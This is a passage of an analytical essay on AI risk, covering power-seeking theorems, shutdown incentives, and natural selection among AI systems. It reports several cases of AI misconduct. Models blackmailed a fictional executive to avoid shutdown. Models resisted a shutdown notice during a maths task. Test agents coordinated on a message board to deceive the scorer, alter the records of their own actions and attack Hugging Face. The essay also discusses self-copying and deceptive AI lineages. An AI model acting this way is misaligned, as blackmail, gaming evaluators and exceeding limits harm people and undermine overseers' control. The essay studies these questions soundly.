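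The third bias, towards acts that leave more choices for later, is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. Suppose ten prizes become available one after another and the agent can take only one. It will take the first only if it likes that prize best, and the chance of that is one in ten, so it will probably wait. But Gallow shows that this is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with safety, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it cannot establish on its own that catastrophe is the default outcome.

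His result is consistent with the worked case. If an agent can keep its choices open only by staying on, then a bias towards keeping choices open is also a bias towards staying on. An agent facing an engineer with a hand on the power switch may well be in that position. But one has to show this for each situation rather than derive it from intelligence alone.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

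The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which earn as much reward as any policy could. Turner and colleagues proved it for worlds with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. They noted that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but expected their main conclusions to apply more widely because researchers aim to make their systems closer to optimal.

Turner has since moved away from this approach. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the emphasis on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". In a remark added to his original post on the theorem, he repeats his point that reward only shapes a network. A reward function for which power-seeking would be optimal may therefore produce a system that never considers seeking power.

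He prefers a later paper he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, which replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing some setting, such as which outcome earns the reward, redirects it to a different outcome. The earlier example of an agent with outcomes "off", A and B shows why this is enough. If the agent picks its favourite only 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, its probability of picking "off", averaged over the six rankings, is ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.1 = ⅓. It therefore stays on two thirds of the time, the same as an agent that always picks its favourite.

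This answers the objection about imperfect systems, but not the one about likely goals, because the average still gives equal weight to all six rankings. Thorstad, who also examined such proofs in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks defenders of the argument still have to justify the distribution of goals. Turner thinks the later result could apply to realistic training. To find out, researchers would have to measure which goals training produces.

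### An agent that people ask to stop

Elliott Thornley, who questioned the completeness assumption in coherence arguments, also proved a result about shutdown in 2024. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. He assumes that the agent's preferences meet several consistency conditions, and that it cares only about what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed, not about whether it interfered. Such an agent will try to stop the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running to what it expects if it is shut down.

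Thorstad replies that this leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent's preferences might also change when someone asks it to stop. It might care about following the request, in which case it is not indifferent to interfering with the button, or it might treat the request as evidence that it is about to do harm.

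Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the second idea in 2016 and 2017. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 and a 20 per cent chance of harming them by 30. The expected value is +2, so it goes ahead. Its supervisor would object to nine out of ten harmful plans but only one out of ten good ones. If the supervisor objects, the probability that the plan is harmful rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 per cent. The expected value of continuing then falls to about −18, so the agent's own goal gives it a reason to stop.

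That solution requires an agent whose goal includes what people want and who trusts the supervisor to know what that is. An agent that wants only to win at chess learns nothing useful from a request to shut down. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train agents to dislike interfering with shutdown, but Thorstad answers that agents would need this specific training only if they were already inclined to ignore people's wishes even in an emergency.

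Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In small simulated grids, the agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but chose randomly whether to press a button that extended the run. This shows that a trained agent can pursue a goal competently without trying to prolong its own operation. However, Thorstad points out that such an agent will often pass up extra time even when it could collect many more coins.

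### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

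The team varied two possible causes: a conflict between the goal in the model's instructions and the company's new direction, and the threat of replacement. When neither was present, none of the models resorted to blackmail. Some did when the replacement was going to pursue the same goal as they had. This condition is the most interesting for whether a model has a goal of its own, because blackmail then does little for the assigned task. But it doesn't show that the model valued its survival, since it may not have believed the company's promise about the replacement's goal or may have slipped into the role of a threatened employee.

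Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers acknowledged that they had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the rates do not indicate how often models would behave like this in ordinary work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from Anthropic's account, in which the company reports at least some harmful behaviour in models from every major provider it tested but says it knows of no such case in real use.

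### A shutdown notice during a list of problems

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI agents, used a much less dramatic test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to work through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

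At that point the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the researchers made clear that it should comply even if this left the work unfinished, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

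Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, suspected that the remaining resistance came from confusion about the instructions. When they told three leading models that allowing the shutdown meant continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

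That last result is strong evidence against a survival goal. A system that valued its own existence should have resisted most when told that the shutdown was permanent, but these models complied. The simplest explanation of the original results is that the models prioritized finishing the problems over obeying a shutdown notice whose authority was unclear. This could still be dangerous, because an agent that works around an unclear order to stop causes the same trouble whatever its reason. Thorstad also notes that most of the 13 models showed little stubborn resistance and that the task involved no significant harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an agent would do when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

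### Continuing a familiar story

Another explanation is that the models recognise a kind of story and continue it. Their training text includes a lot of science fiction about computers refusing to be switched off. An email from an executive who has a secret and plans to shut down an AI that evening looks like the opening of such a story, and blackmail is an obvious next scene. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, among others, objects to the experiments on these grounds, arguing that the results reflect plots in the training data rather than goals of the models' own.

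Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or just signed for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to use signs, later studied recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated the ape researchers' mistakes by attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and working without a clear theory.

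The Anthropic experiments compared many runs with and without the suspected causes, so their evidence is more than anecdotal. But these comparisons do not rule out the story explanation, because removing the threat also removes the plot. In a further test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This seems to show that the model was not just acting out a story, but a model could also have learned from stories that an AI behaves well when it knows people are watching.

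The story explanation fits both results, but the Google DeepMind finding tests it more sharply. Telling a model that it is about to be wiped and replaced makes the familiar story more obvious, so a model that was continuing the story should have resisted more. Instead, the model stopped resisting. Unclear instructions therefore explain Palisade's result better than either a story or a wish to survive. The story explanation remains plausible for the blackmail, where the emails supplied characters, a secret and a deadline.

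A model that is playing a role can still do harm, as with the models fine-tuned on insecure code, but whether it is playing a role or pursuing survival affects how we expect it to behave elsewhere. A role depends on cues in the situation, while a survival goal should make a model protect itself in many settings, including ones that don't resemble a story.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

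OpenAI had been testing whether tens of thousands of agents could exploit known software weaknesses, and had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board that other agents discovered. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

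According to METR, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they had a universal way of cheating within four hours. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them, so they organised large projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer and to alter the records of their own actions. The attack grew out of these projects. METR found that its main purpose seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

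The belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check into operation, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Their behaviour therefore makes sense only in terms of what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, the kind of explanation Dennett called the intentional stance. It is hard to explain as a fixed habit of attacking websites.

The agents did several things similar to the means on Bostrom's list. They gathered information, recruited help and tried to gain control over the process that judged them, although nobody had given them these aims. However, METR's three main findings concern communication, cheating and tampering with records, and none describes agents trying to stay in operation. Some agents even risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the group could learn from the results. An agent that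 thought it was already disqualified had little to lose by this, but the cooperation also suggests that the agents had taken on the role of team members.

The agents did not all behave alike. One decided that the project was malicious and refused to take part, as a reader notes in an online discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also inferred the motives of the agents under investigation partly from those agents' written reasoning, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data.

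### Are there only laboratory anecdotes?

A few months before the attack, the Georgia Tech scholar Milton Mueller argued in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that the idea of artificial general intelligence misleads policymakers. In his article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he dismissed the evidence that AI systems act autonomously as laboratory anecdotes. This fairly described much of what the public had heard by then. The blackmail took place at an imaginary company, the resistance to shutdown during an artificial task, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

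It no longer describes the evidence as a whole. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, but Hugging Face was a real organisation outside it. About 700 agents took part over several days, and outside investigators examined their messages and reasoning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot.

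Whether it refutes Mueller depends on what autonomy means. The agents were clearly autonomous in the sense that they carried out a long and complicated project that nobody ordered or approved. The case that they chose their own final goals is much weaker, because people had set the tasks they were trying to pass.

### Assigned task or own goal

A reader commenting on the investigator's essay suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation fits most of what METR found. Instrumental convergence also predicts such behavior from an agent with an ordinary assigned goal, so the incident supports that part of the thesis more strongly than any of the shutdown experiments do.

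OpenAI asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness, but many agents instead pursued a passing score by any means that worked. METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Nobody had chosen that broader aim, and the agents pursued it beyond the limits they had been given, so it comes close to meeting both conditions for a goal of the agents' own. It is not a clear case because the aim still depended on the assignment. An agent with a different task would presumably have sought a passing score on that one.

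An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell similar agents that their task is impossible and that nobody will score it. If the agents stop, the assignment was driving their effort. If they keep trying to influence the scorer, or start seeking resources that no task requires, they have a goal that outlasts the assignment. To test for a survival goal, researchers could give an agent clear instructions and see whether it still resists a shutdown that would not interfere with its task. The three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested did not resist even when shutdown left their work unfinished.

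Finding the origin of such behaviour also requires access to the training process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for such investigations after the attack. These would examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had strengthened the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies address its causes. If the agents had learned to value passing scores because training rewarded them for passing, clearer instructions might hide the problem without removing it.

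## Natural selection among AI systems

AI changes through training, which adjusts one system at a time, and through selection, as people keep and copy some systems and abandon others. Some researchers think this selection could favour systems that serve their own interests, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose a company runs a thousand slightly different sales agents. Every month it replaces the hundred that keep the fewest subscribers with copies of the hundred that keep the most. One agent happens to bury the instructions for cancelling in long, friendly messages, so its customers stay longer and the company copies it. Within a year, more than half of the agents could be making it hard to cancel. The managers look only at subscriber numbers, and no agent needs to know that the habit keeps it in use.

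### Three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. None requires genes or living bodies, so software can meet them.

| | Models | Prompts | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies train different networks, and users fine-tune them | People word instructions for the same job differently | Agents differ in their model, instructions, tools and memory |
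| Heredity | Developers reuse old weights, data and training methods | People copy a prompt and change a few words | Files and settings carry over to a new copy |
| Differences in reproduction | People download and imitate some models more than others | Users share the prompts that work | Operators run more copies of the agents that earn most |

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks points out that heredity doesn't require exact copying. He gives the example of Microsoft, which replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor's product.

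A small advantage is enough if it lasts. If a variant starts with a share $p_0$ of the population and leaves $1+a$ times as many copies as the rest, then after $t$ generations

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+a)^t.$$

A variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population is outnumbered 99 to 1. If it spreads 5 per cent faster than the rest each generation, it makes up half the population when $1.05^t=99$, which takes about 94 generations. With a 50 per cent advantage, it takes about 11.

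How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If a generation is one cycle of training and releasing a model, lasting between three months and a year, 94 generations take between 23 and 94 years. Agents that copied themselves every hour would reach 94 generations in four days.

People can also counteract selection by changing the systems they copy. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, separates the two effects:

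$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies a system leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes in the trait between a system and its successors. Suppose half of all chatbots flatter their users in 20 per cent of answers and leave 0.9 copies each, while the other half do so in 40 per cent and leave 1.1 copies each. Selection then raises the average from 30 to 31 per cent in one generation. If developers retrain every new copy to flatter one percentage point less, the average stays at 30 per cent.

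### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks reasons in three steps:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

He calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions aren't trying to spread their genes, but a gene that led males to spare all cubs would soon disappear.

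Hendrycks bases his case for the first step on competition. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have all the first's options and more, so they will generally earn more. He also expects companies to check their agents less as months pass without a mistake, and then to give them vaguer tasks, bank accounts and authority over staff. Firms that hold back will lose business to those that don't. He therefore thinks that building some safe systems is not enough, because systems with fewer constraints will outcompete them. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this.

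Extra options help an agent only if it judges them well, as in Gwern's proof about agents and tools. An agent that misjudges its chance of getting caught could ruin its owner.

Evolution also produces cooperation, mainly between relatives and between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks argues that neither kinship nor reciprocity would protect people from AI systems that surpass them in everything. He accepts that AI systems might at first gain from including people in decisions, because a varied group often decides better than a single expert. But he argues that this benefit would end once AI systems were so much more capable that people no longer improved the group's decisions.

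His definition of selfishness makes the second step easier to accept than the conclusion he draws from it. He says an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the term to systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. By that standard, spreadsheets that replaced clerks were selfish too. Selection may well favour this kind of selfishness, but it doesn't follow that the systems will have a goal of surviving, or any goal at all.

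The economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) for reaching an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted to see one applied to AI.

### Patterns that seek influence

In a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related process that can happen during training as well as between systems. Training tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these might be ways of seeking influence, and a system that sought influence would have a reason to score well, because good scores keep it in use. Economies similarly reward firms and officials that are good at gaining influence, whatever else they do.

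Christiano expected people to notice and remove the clumsier cases, leaving the ones that were best at looking helpful. He thought the damage might appear only during a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, when many automated systems stopped behaving well at once and people could no longer manage without them.

Robin Hanson replied the same year that economists already study this kind of problem. A principal, such as a client, hires an agent, such as a lawyer, who knows more and has different interests. The agent can exploit that extra knowledge, but Hanson knew of no finding that the principal's losses become enormous as agents become more intelligent. People often hire advisers more capable than themselves. If an adviser brings in £100 and keeps £30, the client is still £70 better off, and a client who starts to lose money can dismiss the adviser.

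That limit on losses holds only if people can dismiss the agent, and in Christiano's crisis they no longer could. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic research in 2020 and concluded that it did not settle the matter. The models in that research rarely include agents far more capable than the people who hire them, and they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract.

### Breeding and going feral

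In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result.

Their argument uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which arranges evolving populations by how closely they resemble the standard biological case. In that case, offspring inherit from one or two parents, changes are small, and nobody chooses who reproduces. AI differs in each respect. Companies borrow features from their rivals, so one system can inherit from many others. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch. Above all, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

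Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that selection applies to AI, but his prediction of selfishness holds only when nobody is choosing which systems reproduce. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for attack.

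Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves companies little choice. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines competed partly on safety, and security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and is hard to understand, but they see no reason why either difficulty should favour selfishness in particular.

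The aviation example depends on passengers and regulators being able to see the harm. A plane crash is hard to miss, but the managers in the sales agent example saw only that subscribers were staying. When a self-serving habit improves a measure of success that hides the harm, buyers and managers can select for the habit without knowing it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They argue that uncontrolled selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism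 and deception, even in systems as simple as the self-copying programs of the simulated world Tierra.

They also suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, a change in what evolves and how it passes on information. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight earlier transitions in almost four billion years.

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* welcomed the distinction because it is close to Boudry's own between domesticated and feral systems. Boudry disagreed about how far AI had moved from one to the other, and published a shorter version of his objections in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*.

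### Many people choosing

Some developers publish the weights of their models, which anyone can then copy and alter. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in April that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, so the situation looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company might select for obedience, but a social media platform could then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals could select for skill at attack.

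Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced today's crops and dog breeds. He thinks people's varied preferences, which produced very different dogs, also make it less likely that one selfish type of AI system will take over. If a platform selects for addictive systems, the harm comes from people seeking profit, as it does with cigarettes.

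Boudry is right that this isn't uncontrolled selection, because people are still deciding what to copy. But even when people want different things, a trait can spread everywhere if it makes a system more likely to be chosen by all of them. A tutor, a salesman and a therapist might want very different chatbots, but each might keep the one that seemed most useful. Chatbots that seem useful would then spread in all three markets, even where they weren't actually useful. This could happen without anyone choosing it, and no single buyer could reverse it.

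### Intelligence and control

Farmers mostly breed animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't affect whether the animals can be kept in a field. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system get around the people controlling it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives this as one of the main reasons to expect control to weaken in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the April paper. The Centre adds that a system doesn't need superior intelligence to do harm, just as the rabies virus doesn't need it to manipulate the mammals it infects.

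Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades selecting them for playing strength, and they are no harder to control now than when they lost to amateurs. He concludes that a system doesn't develop a desire to survive or dominate just by becoming more intelligent. Someone has to program that desire, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of uncontrolled selection.

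The example shows that ability and inclination are separate, but chess is an unusually favourable case for Boudry because what a chess program learns only helps it play chess. A general agent that gets better at writing software and dealing with people also gets better at the things it would need to do to avoid control. It would still need a reason to avoid control, but an assigned task can provide one without any evolved drive, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

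Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that hides its selfishness because it knows people would reject it. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. However, the system could have acquired its own goal in training. Selection would then explain only why the versions that hide the goal better survive.

Imperfect control could produce resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose each clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary runaway copies but only 90 per cent of a resistant kind, which starts as one copy in a thousand. After three rounds, about half of the surviving copies are resistant, but only about two copies are left from an initial million. Resistance matters if the survivors can multiply between rounds, which is why control over copying is important. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers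 want that control to be centralised, absolute and complete.

### Testing for rare failures

Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding could go wrong, because testing will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge complex systems by what they do. This limits the chance of finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that all breeding relied on phenotypic testing until recently. Breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

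If a system fails with probability $q$ each time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$, which is still 5 per cent when $q$ is about $3/n$. A system that passes 10,000 tests could therefore have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and would fail 300 times a day if people used it a million times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A model like the one that gave bad answers only after a trigger phrase could pass any number of tests that left the phrase out.

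Boudry and Friederich mention that breeders had accidents too, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. But a bad potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers can plant it, while a company can release a flawed model to millions of people in a day. Developers have an advantage over traditional breeders because they can look inside a network, as OpenAI's researchers did with their misaligned models. Such methods give only a partial picture of large systems, however, so rare failures remain a good reason for caution even when people control all the copying.

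### How near uncontrolled selection is

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that such copying makes a shift to uncontrolled selection possible. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

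Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close the danger is. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as an example of AI moving slowly towards open evolution, but people chose the tests that determine which versions survive. They also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI systems lack. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have regulated them more strictly.

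Boudry points out that avoiding a technology as a precaution also causes harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Still, he takes seriously a narrower precautionary principle for irreversible catastrophes.

Uncontrolled selection requires more than self-copying. The copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on, find computers to run on, and last long enough for the better ones to spread. The experiments are good evidence that some AI systems can copy themselves, but they don't show that a population of copies could maintain itself against people trying to remove it.

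Boudry expects some AI systems to escape control eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He imagines a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which obedient AI systems help hunt down the escaped ones. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep their trained obedience for a while, but selection would start to remove it if it slowed their spread.

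### Common ground and a proposal for thresholds

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and colleagues all accept that selection can work on software, that it can produce harmful behaviour without any intention, and that uncontrolled selection among capable AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

A ban or any other rule requires a way to tell when a system is approaching that point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that assessors look at five properties of an agent and the software around it:

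1. It can start new copies of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist from one copy to the next.
3. It has some way of varying them, such as rewriting its own code.
4. Something favours some versions over others, such as a reward, a market or success at avoiding removal.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier agents each one was derived from and to ensure that every variant can be withdrawn. Agents would not be allowed to rent their own computers or deploy themselves without supervision.

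The list is useful because an ordinary test of a model's abilities would miss most of these five properties, and even a mediocre model could have them all. But Rana and Singh's limits are mostly prohibitions rather than measured quantities. Many ordinary agents already keep memories and use browsers, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each property, and in what combination, is too much.

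### When selection would favour helping people

Two papers from 2026 provide formal models of the kind Cowen asked for. Both start from the problem that helping people uses resources a system could otherwise use to spread. If all AI systems benefit equally from a healthy human population, the ones that contribute nothing do best.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, found that helping people can still benefit an AI lineage by making it more likely to survive a widespread failure. Copies of a model share weights and data centres, so one fault can stop them all. If people then restore the copies that have been helpful, a partly helpful lineage recovers, whereas an entirely self-serving one may die out. Growth compounds across generations, so avoiding a near-total loss can add more to long-run growth than growing slightly faster in good times.

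When people restore copies after a failure but give no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of copies that help people is

$$f=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1}-\frac{(1-p)\,h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and $c$ is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a self-serving one with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is above one half. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

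Lo and Zhao use $p=0.02$ for illustration. With that value and $c=0.1$, 20 per cent of the lineage's copies will help people if people never misjudge a copy and the lineage can't restore itself. The share falls to about 8 per cent if people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below roughly 86 per cent. Even with perfect judgement, the share is zero once the lineage's ability to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of people's.

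Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people judge with 90 per cent accuracy and give the copies they approve of a bonus worth at least 12.5 per cent of normal growth, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. But Lo and Zhao find that accurate judging can die out, because it takes effort and people who make no effort share the benefits. Severe penalties based on imperfect judgement can favour systems that only appear helpful, and helpfulness that people establish by controlling AI can erode once the control ends. A partly helpful AI population may not be helpful enough for people to survive.

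These conclusions rely on a very simple model in which each copy either helps or serves itself, independently of the others, and a failure affects the whole lineage at once. Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for real systems, so the model is better evidence about which conditions matter than about what will happen.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another helpful without any human control. In his simulation, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in taking over more farms. A language model makes these decisions by following the agent's constitution, a short list of written principles that the agent revises after every round.

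Agents that simply share with people soon disappear. An agent that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps everything. If every farm changed hands each round, selfish agents could go from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

Refusing to trade with selfish agents helps for a time. In theory, a rule of trading only with agents that share can still fail. Agents that share but never check their partners do just as well while everyone is honest, and selfish agents can then trade with them. A stricter rule also excludes agents that don't enforce the rule themselves. In the simulation, the stricter rule kept agents sharing for longer, but sharing collapsed once selfish agents became established, because strict agents in a minority have almost no one to trade with. Agents that shared and enforced the rule only while they were a large majority kept the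 amount sent to people higher, and for longer, than the alternatives.

Chassang's results hold only if agents need one another and can read each other's principles before trading. If an agent could show a false constitution, refusing to trade with selfish partners would no longer work. Similarly, the insurance in Lo and Zhao's model stops working when people can't tell which copies have helped them.

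Both models describe the spread of whole systems. Chassang notes that the official reports on the Hugging Face attack don't suggest that the agents copied themselves. Instead, ideas spread as agents with access to the message board persuaded others to join them. Strict control over copying AI systems would not prevent this, because an agent can pass on a way of cheating in a single message.

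## Experiments in digital evolution

Formal models of selection depend on assumptions about how AI systems vary and spread. Researchers have also put programs under selection to see what spreads, using tiny programs since the early 1990s and, more recently, language-model agents.

### Programs that compete for memory

In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer inhabited only by programs. Ray wrote the first one by hand, and it could only copy itself into nearby memory. Random errors altered some copies, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions parasitism and symbiosis among the results. A parasite in Tierra lacked copying instructions and ran those of a neighbour. Boudry adds that hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites, also emerged, along with deception and arms races between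 attackers and defenders. Ray had set no task and did not choose which programs survived. This uncontrolled selection inside a sealed computer produced selfish behaviour in programs far too simple to intend it.

Tierra did not produce programs with a wide range of abilities. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes its dynamics as limited but interesting. A likely reason is that a program's surroundings contained only memory, processor time and other programs, so skills unrelated to these brought little advantage. Extra code also slows copying. If copying time is proportional to length, a program of 80 instructions that acquires 20 more takes 25 per cent longer to copy itself, and shorter rivals will outbreed it unless the new code offsets the delay.

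In Avida, a later system, programs also descend from a hand-written ancestor, but those that perform certain calculations get more time to run. The ability to do these calculations can therefore spread even though it does not help with copying. But people choose which calculations are rewarded with extra time, and an ability not on their list spreads only if it helps a program in some other way.

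Simple programs can also beat complex ones. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Coreworld, a system from 1990 in which copiers only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a more complex copier, it failed to spread and eventually died out because of errors in its own copying.

### Copying programs from random code

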